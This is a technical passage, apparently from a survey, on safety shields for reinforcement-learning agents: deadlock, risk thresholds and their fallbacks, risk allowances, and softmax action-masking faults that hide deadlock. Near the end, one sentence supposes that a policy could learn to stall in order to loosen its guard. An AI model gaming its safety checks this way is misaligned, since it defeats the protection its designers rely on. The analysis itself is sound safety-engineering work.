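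They tested the approach on a simulated robot that had to reach a target without a map, using distance readings in 23 directions. Collision rules limited how far the robot could turn or drive towards an obstacle. A loop rule stopped it from repeating a recent action in the same place, with positions and actions grouped into cells. Kim and colleagues first ran the guard without checking realizability, for 500 episodes at each setting, and counted the episodes in which it found no permitted action:

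| Recent moves remembered | 3 action cells | 5 action cells | 30 action cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

With 100 remembered moves and 30 action cells, no episode deadlocked, but the realizability check rejected the setting, likely because 100 remembered moves are enough to block all 30 cells in one place. Testing can miss such a case. If one episode in 200 deadlocked, a test of 500 episodes would have about an 8 per cent chance of finding none.

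A guard can fail this check even if the robot would never deadlock. The check requires an action for every combination of observation and memory, including some that the guarded robot may never reach, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too cautious. In the three-state example, such a check would reject the guard because B has no safe action, even though the guard never lets the system enter B.

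A successful check shows that the robot can always obey the rules, but not that the rules prevent harm. Kim and colleagues illustrate their notation with an agent on a line that must not go below zero. Their deliberately simplified rule forbids steps below $-1$ when the agent's position is below 1. The agent can always obey this rule by standing still, but the rule also lets an agent at 0.5 take a step of $-0.9$ and end at $-0.4$.

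Gaps in perception have a similar effect. In the navigation tests, one policy without distance readings still collided in about 1 per cent of episodes under the full guard. Kim and colleagues attribute these collisions to the robot's limited view and expect that adding distance sensors would prevent them. The guard also has to find the permitted action in time to use it, and they list this computing time as an open problem.

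### A risk allowance carried in the state

A guard that tolerates no risk may permit no action from the start, and a memoryless guard with a risk threshold can lead the system into deadlock. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) avoids both problems by limiting the risk of the whole run to $p$ and including the remaining risk allowance in the state.

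They first calculate a number $\beta(s)$ for each state, which is at least the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state that any behaviour can achieve from $s$. These numbers must also be inductive, which means that in every safe state some action satisfies

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\beta(s') \le \beta(s).$$

The system carries an allowance $q$, which equals $p$ at the start. At each step the policy chooses an action and also assigns an allowance $\alpha(s')$ to each state that might come next. The guard accepts the choice if

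$$\alpha(s') \ge \beta(s') \text{ for every } s', \qquad \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\alpha(s') \le q.$$

The policy may also choose at random between actions, in which case the second condition applies to the average. The proof that an acceptable choice always exists takes four steps:

1. Before the run, the designer checks that $\beta$ of the starting state is at most $p$. The first allowance is therefore large enough.
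2. Suppose that $q \ge \beta(s)$ in the current state. Because $\beta$ is inductive, some action has an average $\beta(s')$ of at most $\beta(s)$, and therefore of at most $q$.
3. The policy can choose that action and set every $\alpha(s')$ equal to $\beta(s')$. This choice meets both conditions, so the set of permitted choices is not empty.
4. Whichever permitted choice the policy actually makes, the first condition ensures that the next allowance is at least $\beta$ of the next state. Step 2 then applies again.

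In the earlier example of the drone and the courtyard, the limit is 0.1. To enter the gap between the buildings, the policy must assign the courtyard an allowance of at least 0.4, the risk of the safest way out. This uses $0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$ of the limit. That leaves 0.02 for open air, which the drone reaches with probability 0.8, so its allowance there can be at most $0.02/0.8 = 0.025$. If a gust pushes the drone into the courtyard, it arrives with an allowance of 0.4 and may take the safest way out. If it reaches open air, it is not allowed to fly straight into a second such gap, because that would require an allowance of 0.08 and it has at most 0.025.

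Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every memoryless policy trained in this extended system keeps the total risk within $p$. With exact values of $\beta$, the best policy in the extended system is also the best of all policies that respect the limit. This is compatible with the proof by Heck and colleagues that some systems have no shield that both enforces a limit and leaves every safe policy unchanged, because here the policy must output allowances as well as actions. In Heck and colleagues' example with two rooms and a limit of 0.5, a policy that will take the fatal action in one room must assign that room an allowance of 1 and the other an allowance of 0. Because the guard needs this information, engineers can't simply attach it to a finished policy that outputs only actions.

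The usual method of calculating $\beta$, value iteration, approaches the true risk from below, so stopping early gives figures that are too low. If the calculated $\beta$ for the courtyard were 0.3, the drone could arrive there with an allowance of 0.3 when its safest way out carried a risk of 0.4. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use interval iteration, which also gives an upper bound. They applied it to several environments, including a version of Pacman whose safety model had over 100,000 states. The guarded policies stayed within the limit throughout training, though they usually learned somewhat more slowly than unguarded ones, and much more slowly in the two tasks with a dangerous direct route.

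### What the proofs assume

The winning-region guarantee holds only if the starting state lies in $W$, a condition that Alshiekh and colleagues leave implicit in their proof. The risk-allowance guarantee holds only if $\beta$ of the starting state does not exceed $p$. A designer can check either condition before deployment. Because the allowance covers an unlimited run, a risk that never goes away makes $\beta$ equal to 1, so no limit below 1 can be met.

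Checking that the model is correct is harder. Alshiekh and colleagues need only a coarse model, but it must include everything the environment might do. In their game, the system wins whenever the environment behaves in a way the model excludes, because the guard has to work only in environments that fit the model. Therefore, once the guard observes such behaviour, it permits every action from then on, which avoids deadlock but leaves the system unprotected.

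When engineers estimate the model from data, the guarantee becomes a matter of probability. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a guard from a fixed set of recorded transitions. They know which transitions are possible but have to estimate their probabilities. For an action that occurs $N$ times in the data, they put a margin around each estimate of

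$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}},$$

where $\delta_T$ is the permitted chance of error for one transition. Like the robust guard of Brorholt and colleagues, theirs then assumes the worst case within these margins. It permits an action if the system can still reach a target without first entering an unsafe state, with a failure probability of at most $\theta$.

The safety theorem of Galesloot and colleagues assumes that the limit $\theta$ is feasible, meaning that every state has at least one action that meets it. The theorem therefore assumes that deadlock is impossible and does not prove it. This assumption is hard to meet with little data. The experiments allow a total error probability of 0.1, which, in a model with 800 transitions, gives a margin of 0.22 for an action that occurs 100 times. Three of the four test environments use a limit of 0.2, so the guard would reject an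 action that might lead straight to an unsafe state, even if it never did so in those 100 cases. Where no action meets the limit, Galesloot and colleagues permit the action closest to it and any others nearly as good, but the theorem does not cover those states.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* proves a bound on the risk of a whole run, assuming that the system starts in a safe state and never gets "stuck", the paper's term for deadlock. If each permitted action has a risk of at most $\lambda$, the risk over $n$ steps is at most $1-(1-\lambda)^n$. This bound can be weak, reaching about 0.96 for $\lambda = 0.1$ and 30 steps. The paper contrasts its fixed limit with relative thresholds, which always permit the safest action but give no such bound.

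The paper also suggests estimating before deployment how often the system will get stuck. In its study of a taxiing aircraft, a model checker calculated this probability for runs of up to 30 steps. When the guard treated the vision system's single estimate of the aircraft's position as correct, at least one action was permitted in every state, so the aircraft could never get stuck. The revised guard used a set of possible positions and permitted only actions acceptable in all of them. The aircraft seldom got stuck when these sets were designed to contain the true position 95 per cent of the time, but it was very likely to get stuck with the larger sets needed for 99 or 99.5 per cent.

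## Lowering the threshold when no action passes

When a guard deadlocks because of a threshold, the simplest response is to lower the threshold. Ashrov and Katz suggest this for the revised version of their conservative-action rule, which applies a confidence threshold to the Turtlebot's moves. If no unblocked move meets the threshold, the rule can lower it until one does. This works only if at least one move is unblocked, because the rule may never pick a blocked move.

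The robot with three moves was deadlocked because an obstacle blocked Left, and Forward at 0.2 and Right at 0.3 were both below the 0.4 threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 permits Right, so the robot can move again. If hard blocks ruled out all three moves, lowering the threshold to zero would still leave the robot with no permitted move.

### Lowering a confidence threshold

Ashrov and Katz do not specify how far to lower the threshold at a time, but the size of the step affects the result. Steps of 0.1 stop at 0.3, where only Right passes. A step of 0.2 goes straight to 0.2 and admits Forward as well, so a controller that picks at random might choose Forward even though the network prefers Right. The guard can avoid steps altogether by calculating the highest threshold that admits something. If $U(s)$ is the set of unblocked actions and $p(a)$ is the confidence in action $a$, the new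 threshold is

$$\tau' = \min\Big(\tau,\ \max_{a \in U(s)} p(a)\Big).$$

When no unblocked action meets the original threshold, $\tau'$ admits only the one with the highest score, or several if they tie. Katz's original design reaches the same action by going down the network's ranking until it finds one that no rule blocks. A threshold that the guard can lower without limit therefore makes no difference to a controller that always takes its highest-ranked unblocked action. It matters for controllers that choose at random, like the Turtlebot's, because it removes low-probability moves from the draw whenever a more probable one is available.

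Rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 after a hard block has the same effect as lowering the threshold from $\tau$ to $\tau(1-b)$, where $b$ is the total probability of the blocked actions. For the three-move robot, the threshold falls from 0.4 to $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$.

Ashrov and Katz ran their experiments with the first version of the rule, which keeps its threshold fixed. They proposed lowering the threshold only later in the paper, as part of a new kind of scenario that they planned to add to the existing software. The Turtlebot's higher success rates are therefore evidence for having a threshold, but not for lowering it when no move passes.

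### Rules for risk thresholds

Loosening a guard that uses a risk threshold means raising the threshold so that riskier actions pass. Let $r(a)$ be the risk of action $a$ in the current state, and let $r_{\min}$ be the lowest risk among the available actions. An absolute threshold $\varepsilon$ permits an action if $r(a) \le \varepsilon$, so it permits nothing when $r_{\min} > \varepsilon$. Researchers have proposed several ways to handle this case.

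The guard in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) permits only the lowest-risk action when no action meets the risk limit. It calculates the risks while the system is running. For example, while a service robot travels along a corridor, the guard works out the risk of each direction the robot could take at the next junction.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, use the same fallback in TempestPy, a software library that adds guards to standard reinforcement learning environments. They call a state "dangerous" if no action in it meets the risk limit. Their sample configuration sets this limit to 0.05 over 15 steps. In a dangerous state, the guard permits the least risky action even if its risk is 0.4, which may surprise a user who expects the guard to reject anything above 0.05.

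Brorholt and colleagues and Galesloot and colleagues permit a band of actions around the safest one. If no action meets the limit, their guards permit every action with

$$r(a) \le r_{\min} + \kappa.$$

The band lets the policy choose among actions that are almost equally safe. Brorholt and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 0.01 with a limit of 0.05. Galesloot and colleagues used values of $\kappa$ from 0.01 to 0.05, with limits from 0.01 to 0.2.

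Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, replace the absolute limit with a relative rule. They argue that in some states every action carries a large risk, yet one may still be much safer than the others. Their guard permits an action if

$$\delta \cdot r(a) \le r_{\min},$$

where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\delta = 1$ only the safest action passes, and with $\delta = 0$ every action does. A higher $\delta$ therefore makes the guard stricter, whereas a higher $\varepsilon$ or $\kappa$ makes it looser.

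Suppose a system has three available actions with risks of 0.30, 0.33 and 0.60:

| Rule | Highest risk it permits | Actions permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | 0.05 | none |
| Fallback to the safest action | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Band, $\kappa = 0.05$ | 0.35 | 0.30 and 0.33 |
| Relative rule, $\delta = 0.95$ | about 0.316 | 0.30 |
| Relative rule, $\delta = 0.5$ | 0.60 | all three |

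With $\delta = 0.5$, the relative rule permits any action up to twice as risky as the safest. That allows at most 0.001 of extra risk when the lowest risk is 0.001, but up to 0.30 here, where the lowest risk is 0.30. If some action has no risk, $r_{\min}$ is zero, and any $\delta$ above zero blocks every action with even a tiny risk, including many that an absolute limit of 0.05 would permit. The relative rule therefore tends to be stricter than an absolute limit in safe states and looser in dangerous ones.

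Near the limit, a guard that combines an absolute limit with a band can permit more actions in a slightly more dangerous state. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\kappa = 0.01$, if the safest action has a risk of 0.05, the guard permits nothing above 0.05. If the safest action has a risk of 0.051, the band applies and the guard permits risks up to 0.061.

### Why the relative rule cannot cause a deadlock

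Jansen and colleagues state as a lemma that a system with their guard is free of deadlock if and only if the system without the guard is. Suppose that every state has at least one available action and that the number of actions is finite. Some action $a^*$ then has the lowest risk, so $r(a^*) = r_{\min}$. Because $\delta$ is at most 1,

$$\delta \cdot r(a^*) = \delta \cdot r_{\min} \le r_{\min},$$

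and the guard permits $a^*$. In the other direction, the guard only removes actions, so it cannot supply one in a state that had none. The safest action also passes under the fallback to the safest action and under the band, so neither of those can deadlock either.

The lemma applies to a guard with no other rules. In the example above with $\delta = 0.95$, suppose a hard block forbids the action with a risk of 0.30. The action with a risk of 0.33 still fails because $0.95 \times 0.33$ is about 0.314, which is above 0.30, so the guard permits nothing. The designer can prevent this by calculating $r_{\min}$ only over the unblocked actions. The lowest risk is then 0.33, and that action passes. If hard blocks forbid every action, the guard permits nothing, whatever the value of $\delta$.

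Keeping the safest action available also keeps the risk figures accurate, since they are calculated as if the system will make the safest choices afterwards. Jansen and colleagues show that their guard leaves these figures unchanged, because it never removes the safest choice in any later state. An absolute limit without a fallback can remove it. In the courtyard example, the risk of 0.08 for entering the gap is calculated as if the drone can take the best way out, but such a limit would block that route. If the drone then hovered in the gusts until it hit a wall, the real risk would be higher than 0.08.

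These rules need a finite horizon to be useful. If an accident is certain over an unlimited run, every action has a risk of 1 and ties for safest, so all the fallbacks permit every action. With a horizon of ten steps, which Jansen and colleagues used in their experiments, the risks usually still differ between actions.

Jansen and colleagues also consider a stricter measure of risk, which assumes that the system makes the worst possible choices after the current action. If this risk is below a fixed limit, the action is acceptable whatever the policy does next. They warn that a guard based on this measure can deadlock and may restrict the system too much.

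### Comparing risks or comparing safety probabilities

A designer could apply a relative rule to the probability of staying safe, $1 - r(a)$, and permit an action if its safety probability is at least $\delta$ times the highest one available:

$$1 - r(a) \ge \delta\,(1 - r_{\min}).$$

Like the rule of Jansen and colleagues, this rule always permits the safest action, but one rule can permit a riskier action that the other blocks. Suppose one action has a risk of 0.001 and another has a risk of 0.3, with $\delta = 0.6$. The comparison of risks blocks the riskier action, because $0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$, which is far above 0.001. The comparison of safety probabilities permits it, because its safety probability of 0.7 is above $0.6 \times 0.999$, or about 0.6.

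The results differ because one risk can be 300 times another while the corresponding safety probabilities are still fairly close. When every action is very dangerous, comparing safety probabilities can be stricter than comparing risks. If two actions have risks of 0.90 and 0.95, comparing risks permits both, since $0.6 \times 0.95 = 0.57$, which is less than 0.90. Their safety probabilities are 0.10 and 0.05, and comparing those blocks the riskier action because 0.05 is less than $0.6 \times 0.10 = 0.06$. An engineer who copies a value of $\delta$ from a paper therefore needs to check which probability it applies to.

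### Loosening the rule when progress stalls

A guard that always permits the safest action can still leave the system at a standstill, because the safest action may be to keep away from everything, including the goal. Jansen and colleagues propose iterative weakening for this case. The guard monitors the system's progress on its task, such as the number of packages it has delivered. If progress stops, the guard lowers $\delta$ by a small amount, which may permit more actions. As soon as the system makes progress again, the guard restores the old value. The guard stores the risks in a table, so it can change $\delta$ during a run without recalculating them.

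Iterative weakening does not work well if the system can wait without risk. Suppose a robot at a crossing can wait with no risk, drive across with a risk of 0.01, or drive towards another vehicle with a risk of 0.8. Since $r_{\min}$ is zero, lowering $\delta$ from 0.9 to 0.1 admits no new action. Only $\delta = 0$ admits driving across, and it also admits driving towards the other vehicle. A guard that raised an absolute risk limit in small steps would admit driving across long before it admitted driving towards the other vehicle.

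Jansen and colleagues tested their guard in the video game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They first learned how the ghosts move from games in small mazes, and used this to calculate the risk that a ghost would catch the player within ten steps. The player earned 10 points for each dot and 500 for collecting them all, and lost 1 point for each step and 500 if a ghost caught it. The table gives the average results during 300 training games:

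| Maze size and number of ghosts | Score without guard | Score with guard | Games won without guard | Games won with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | −359.6 | 535.3 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | −195.6 | 253.9 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | −220.8 | −40.5 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0% | 0% |

In the largest maze, the guarded player scored much more but never won. Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead is not enough to keep the ghosts from surrounding the player. The relative rule then still permits a move, but every move is dangerous.

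They also simulated a warehouse in which a fork-lift collects packages and delivers them to an exit. Other fork-lifts use the same narrow corridors, and the area near the exit is crowded. Without a guard, the fork-lift delivered all its packages without a collision in 16 per cent of runs. Guarding the two crossings nearest the exit raised this to 31 per cent, and guarding the nearest eight raised it to 71 per cent. Guarding more than eight made little difference.

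The Pac-Man and warehouse experiments show that a relative guard can help a simple learning agent a great deal. But they provide little evidence about iterative weakening, because Jansen and colleagues compared a guard that included it with no guard. They did not report results for the same guard with a fixed $\delta$, or how often the guard loosened the rule. The agents also chose actions from just a few features, such as the distance to the nearest dot, so the results may not carry over to stronger policies.

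### Experiments with a band around the safest action

In most environments, the guard in Brorholt and colleagues (2026) needed the band mainly at the start of training. In the aircraft environment, no action met the nominal 5 per cent limit in most states, so the guard continued to use the band for most decisions.

After training, they used a model checker to calculate the probability that an episode with the final policy would be unsafe. These are the averages over 100 repetitions with the standard settings:

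| Environment | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|
| Aircraft | 8.3% |
| Antlion | 4.4% |
| Sinkholes | 3.7% |
| Crossroads | 0.0% |
| Gravity | 4.0% |

In the antlion environment, an agent has to get past a stationary predator without slipping towards it, and in sinkholes it has to reach goals without falling into holes. Only the aircraft figure is above 5 per cent. The limit applies to individual actions, not to whole episodes, so this figure does not mean that the guard broke its rule. It does show that a guard that always leaves the policy an action can still allow more accidents than a user might expect from a 5 per cent limit.

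Brorholt and colleagues suggest that part of the problem comes from how the guard learns. It judges each action by the upper end of its estimated risk range, and that range narrows with experience, so a familiar action can seem safer than an unfamiliar one even if it is more dangerous. Suppose the guard has good data on one action and estimates its risk at between 0.10 and 0.12. It has little data on another, whose true risk is 0.02, and estimates that risk at between 0 and 0.5. A fallback to the safest action compares 0.12 with 0.5 and chooses the first action, which is more dangerous. The agent then gathers more data about that action and none about the safer one, except when it explores at random.

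The effect of update frequency in the aircraft environment fits this explanation. When the guard updated its model every 250 episodes, 12.9 per cent of the final policy's episodes were unsafe, compared with 7.0 per cent when it updated every 2,000 episodes. Early updates may commit the agent to a poor route before it has tried others. The trend was roughly reversed in the gravity environment, where the share of unsafe episodes rose from 0.0 to 8.2 per cent as updates became less frequent. Brorholt and colleagues conclude that no single update interval is best.

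Switching from the band to the ordinary limit can also disrupt learning. In three environments, rewards fell when the guard first updated after 1,000 episodes, because the new guard permitted very different actions and the policy had to adapt. Rewards recovered over time.

Galesloot and colleagues (2026) built guards from recorded data, used a band in them, and ran each experiment 1,000 times. In one environment, Frozen Lake, the agent must cross a grid to a goal while avoiding holes. With small datasets, the guarded policies almost always avoided the holes but did not reach the goal. This was a standstill rather than a deadlock, because the guard left them some action in every state. In another environment, with randomly generated transitions, guarded policies trained on little data had average rewards slightly below zero. Only unsafe states give negative rewards there, so some runs must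 have been unsafe. Galesloot and colleagues explain that many actions in this environment risk eventually leading to a trap, so a completely safe policy may not exist.

Neither group tested the band separately. Brorholt and colleagues varied the horizon, the method of estimating risks and the interval between updates, but did not report results for different values of $\kappa$. Galesloot and colleagues compared guarded learning with unguarded learning. Neither study therefore shows whether a band is better or worse than permitting only the safest action.

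### The risks of a loosened guard

Lowering a confidence threshold gives the guard no new information about danger. Ashrov and Katz interpret the network's probabilities as its confidence that each move will bring the robot closer to the target. When the threshold drops from 0.4 to 0.3, the three-move robot can turn right, but nobody has checked whether there is a staircase there. Only the hard blocks can protect the robot from a staircase, and they cover only the dangers that the engineers anticipated. The Turtlebot's obstacle rule, for example, never blocked a turn.

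Lowering the threshold also readmits the kind of low-confidence move that often led weaker agents to crash. The danger may be smaller than it was without a threshold, since the guard admits these moves only when no move passes the original threshold. If it calculates the new threshold directly, it can admit only those with the highest confidence. Whether this leads to fewer accidents than stopping depends on how dangerous the admitted moves are, which the confidence scores do not measure.

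Risk thresholds have the advantage that the guard knows, at least according to its model, how dangerous each exception is. But repeated small risks add up. If a system makes 30 independent decisions and each has a 2 per cent chance of causing an accident, the probability of at least one accident is

$$1 - 0.98^{30} \approx 0.45.$$

Even if the decisions are not independent, the probability is at most $30 \times 0.02 = 0.60$. This calculation applies when each 2 per cent covers a separate danger. If the guard looks 100 steps ahead at every step, successive risk figures partly include the same danger, so adding them overstates the total.

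In the crossroads environment of Brorholt and colleagues, a guard with a short horizon let the agent enter a dangerous road that it could not leave. Once no action met the limit, the band let the agent continue. By then the fallback made little difference to safety, because the guard had already let the agent take that road at the junction.

A guard can keep its exceptions from adding avoidable risk, in the sense that Heck and colleagues define, by permitting only the safest action. A band adds at most $\kappa$ of avoidable risk at each decision. If the risk figures are correct and cover the rest of the run, $n$ decisions within the band raise the total risk by at most $n\kappa$ above the lowest achievable from the start. For the aircraft, whose episodes last 20 steps, $\kappa = 0.01$ gives a maximum increase of 0.20. Under the relative rule, a single decision can add up to

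$$r_{\min}\left(\frac{1}{\delta} - 1\right),$$

which is 0.30 when $r_{\min} = 0.30$ and $\delta = 0.5$.

None of these rules tracks the risk the system has already taken. A drone that has just escaped a courtyard at a risk of 0.4 follows the same rule at the next gap as one that has flown safely. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this by carrying a risk allowance in the state, but their policy has to be trained to use it. Engineers can add a fallback to almost any existing policy, which probably explains part of its appeal.

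### Limits on loosening the guard

Before loosening a threshold, a guard can check whether newer information makes an action acceptable. Könighofer and colleagues propose recalculating the risks whenever another vehicle or robot makes a decision that the guard had treated as random. Suppose a robot needs to enter a corridor. Another robot will turn into the same corridor with probability 0.2, and if it does, the two will collide with probability 0.5. Entering therefore has a risk of 0.1, above the limit of 0.05. If the other robot turns away, the risk falls to zero and the guard can permit the move without changing the limit. If it turns in, the risk rises to 0.5. This method requires time to recalculate and a safe way for the robot to wait.

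Könighofer and colleagues also advise choosing a horizon longer than the distance between neighbouring decision points. With a shorter horizon, the guard may send the robot into a corridor without having assessed the risks at the other end. A longer horizon may keep the robot out of some states where the guard would have to loosen its limit.

If the guard has to loosen a threshold, the designer can limit how far it goes. Ashrov and Katz do not propose a minimum confidence, and Jansen and colleagues do not give a minimum $\delta$ for iterative weakening. With a minimum confidence of 0.25, the guard could still admit Right in the three-move example. With that minimum, however, the robot would remain deadlocked in a state where the network gives a blocked move 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each. The designer therefore has to specify what the robot does in such a state, for instance stop.

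A maximum risk requires the same kind of default, and it improves safety only if the default is less dangerous than the actions the guard rejects. Suppose the maximum is 0.2 and a drone's safest way out of a courtyard has a risk of 0.4. If the drone can land with a risk of 0.05, landing is better. If its only alternative is to hover in strong gusts with a risk of 0.7, the maximum makes the drone less safe. Designers can avoid this by including landing and hovering among the available actions and calculating their risks too. The safest-action rule would then choose landing in the first case and the way out in the second, without any maximum.

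Limiting the number of exceptions limits the accumulated risk. If each exception has an independent risk of 2 per cent and the designer accepts a total of 10 per cent, the guard can make five exceptions, because $1 - 0.98^5$ is about 0.096 and a sixth would raise the total to about 0.114. Counting works only if the exceptions carry similar risks, since a single exception with a risk of 40 per cent exceeds the whole allowance. Adding up the risks is more accurate but needs a trustworthy model to estimate them. Once the system has used up its allowance, the designer must again decide what it should do by default, and refusing a sixth exception is sensible only if that default is safer.

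Logging each exception helps engineers check whether the guard actually applies its nominal threshold. The record kept by Brorholt and colleagues showed that their aircraft guard rarely applied its 5 per cent limit. A useful log would include the state, the original and loosened thresholds, the risk of every available action and the action the system took. If the guard estimates risk as a range, the log should include both ends. A range from 0.01 to 0.40 suggests the guard needs more data, while a range from 0.38 to 0.40 means the state is dangerous and engineers should look for the earlier decision that led to it.

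The guard also has to restore the original threshold afterwards. The safest-action rule and the band do this automatically, because the guard applies the original limit in every state. Ashrov and Katz do not specify whether a lowered confidence threshold stays in force at the next decision. If it did, one difficult state could weaken the guard for the rest of the run. For example, if the three-move robot's guard lowered its threshold to 0.3 to admit Right and kept it there, it would accept all three moves in a later state where the network assigns them 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, although none meets the original threshold of 0.4.

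Iterative weakening restores $\delta$ when the system makes progress, so the definition of progress determines how long the guard stays loose. If collecting one dot counts as progress in Pac-Man, the guard may loosen its rule until the player collects a dot, restore it, and repeat the cycle at the next dot. Each loosened period may be short, but each one adds risk. A policy trained with this mechanism might also learn to stall, because stalling loosens the guard. Jansen and colleagues did not test for this, but an engineer could check by comparing how often the policy stalls with and without iterative weakening.

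## Choosing among the actions that remain

Once at least one action passes the guard, under the original rules or after the guard has loosened a threshold, the controller still has to pick one. Suppose a robot's policy gives a probability of 0.5 to driving straight ahead, but an obstacle blocks that move. Four turns remain, and all of them meet a risk limit of 0.05:

| Turn | Policy's probability | Risk | Predicted future reward |
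|---|---|---|---|
| 20° left | 0.15 | 0.04 | 2 |
| 30° right | 0.20 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 90° left | 0.10 | 0.02 | 6 |
| 90° right | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |

The usual selection rules disagree about which turn to take:

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| The policy's next-highest score | 30° right |
| The action closest to the policy's proposal | 20° left |
| The lowest risk | 90° right |
| The highest predicted reward | 90° left |
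| A fixed safe action | whichever turn the designer chose in advance |
| A random draw | any of the four |

### Rankings and fixed substitutes

Ashrov and Katz mention choosing the output with the next-highest score as one way to replace a blocked output. Brorholt and colleagues use a similar rule, in which the controller takes the permitted action with the highest Q-value. The policy learns a Q-value for each action, which estimates the total future reward after taking it. This rule takes almost no extra computation because the policy has already scored every action.

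The guard that Alshiekh and colleagues place after the policy replaces an unsafe action with an "arbitrary but fixed" safe one. This keeps the system safe but doesn't take its task into account. If the fixed action in the example is the 90° right turn, the robot turns right every time it meets the obstacle, even if its goal is on the left. They therefore suggest that the policy submit a ranked list of some or all actions. The guard takes the first safe action on the list and picks one from outside it only if every listed action is unsafe.

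Choosing the action with the lowest risk makes most sense when no action meets the limit, which is when the guard of Könighofer and colleagues uses this rule. When several actions meet the limit, the rule can give up a lot of progress for a small gain in safety. In the example, it reduces the risk from 0.02 to 0.01 but also reduces the predicted reward from 6 to 0.

### Drawing at random

A random choice among the remaining actions can follow the policy's probabilities or ignore them. Ashrov and Katz's Turtlebot controller follows them. It draws a move from the policy and, if a rule blocks that move, draws again until it gets one that is allowed.

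Redrawing has the same effect as rescaling the probabilities of the unblocked actions so that they sum to 1. Let $b$ be the total probability of the blocked actions and $p(a)$ the probability of an unblocked action $a$. The controller selects $a$ on draw $k$ if the first $k-1$ draws were all blocked and the next draw is $a$, which has probability $b^{k-1}p(a)$. Adding up over all draws gives

$$p(a) + b\,p(a) + b^2 p(a) + \dots = \frac{p(a)}{1-b}.$$

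In the example, $b = 0.5$, so each probability doubles. The robot turns 30° right with probability 0.4, 20° left with 0.3, 90° left with 0.2 and 90° right with 0.1.

Each draw succeeds with probability $1-b$, so the controller needs $1/(1-b)$ draws on average. This means two draws in the example, but 50 if the blocked actions have a total probability of 0.98. The controller can avoid repeated draws by calculating the rescaled probabilities directly.

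A uniform draw gives every permitted action the same probability, so each turn in the example gets 0.25. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) lists it as one of two common ways to replace an unsafe action, along with a failsafe controller. A uniform draw ignores what the policy has learned about which safe actions are useful. If the only two permitted actions have probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01 under the policy, rescaling selects the first 90% of the time, while a uniform draw selects it half the time.

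Ashrov and Katz's revised confidence rule falls between the two. The controller draws one action from the policy's probabilities and keeps it if its probability meets the threshold. Otherwise, it picks at random among the actions that meet the threshold. Suppose three unblocked moves have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.3. Redrawing until a move meets the threshold would select the first two with probabilities 0.625 and 0.375. The revised rule would select them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 if its second pick is uniform, which the paper does not specify.

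### A software fault that hides a deadlock

Programmers usually rescale the probabilities by changing the network's scores. The network gives each action $i$ a score $l_i$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}.$$

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes removing an action by replacing its score with a large negative number, such as $-10^8$. In its example, four actions each have a score of 1 and so a probability of 0.25. Masking one reduces its probability to almost zero and raises the others to about 0.33. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) still describes this as a common method.

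The method fails if the guard blocks every action. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so if all four scores are $-10^8$, each forbidden action gets a probability of 0.25, and the controller carries one of them out. The probabilities look normal and sum to 1, so nothing in the output reveals the deadlock. A robot with three possible moves, all blocked, would turn towards the obstacle on its left one time in three.

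Some programs add the large negative number to a blocked action's score instead of replacing the score with it. *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this version and notes that it suppresses blocked actions only if at least one valid action remains. If none does, every score falls by the same amount and the policy's original probabilities return. The three-move robot would then turn left with probability 0.5, as it would without a guard. In practice, rounding may change this result, because standard 32-bit numbers near 100 million are 8 apart. Adding $-10^8$ therefore erases small differences between scores and often makes the forbidden actions equally likely.

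*Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) sets the scores of blocked actions to minus infinity instead. With three equally likely actions, blocking one gives probabilities of exactly 1/2, 1/2 and 0. If all three are blocked, the formula divides zero by zero and the probabilities are undefined. Undefined probabilities are easier to detect than plausible ones, provided the program checks for them before choosing an action.

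A safer program counts the permitted actions before it calculates any probabilities. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, include this check in their definition of a guarded policy. Let $S(s,a)$ be 1 if the guard permits action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 if it does not. The guarded policy is

$$\pi^S(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid s)\,S(s,a)/Z & \text{if the guard permits at least one action,} \\ \pi_{\text{default}}(a \mid s) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

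where $Z$ is the policy's total probability for the permitted actions. The check matters for their guard because it stores every catastrophic mistake in a table and never allows the same action in the same state again. The list of blocked actions can therefore only grow.

The formula still fails if the policy's probability for each permitted action is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The program then divides by $Z = 0$, even though the system is not deadlocked. Programmers can handle this case separately, for instance by drawing uniformly from the permitted actions.

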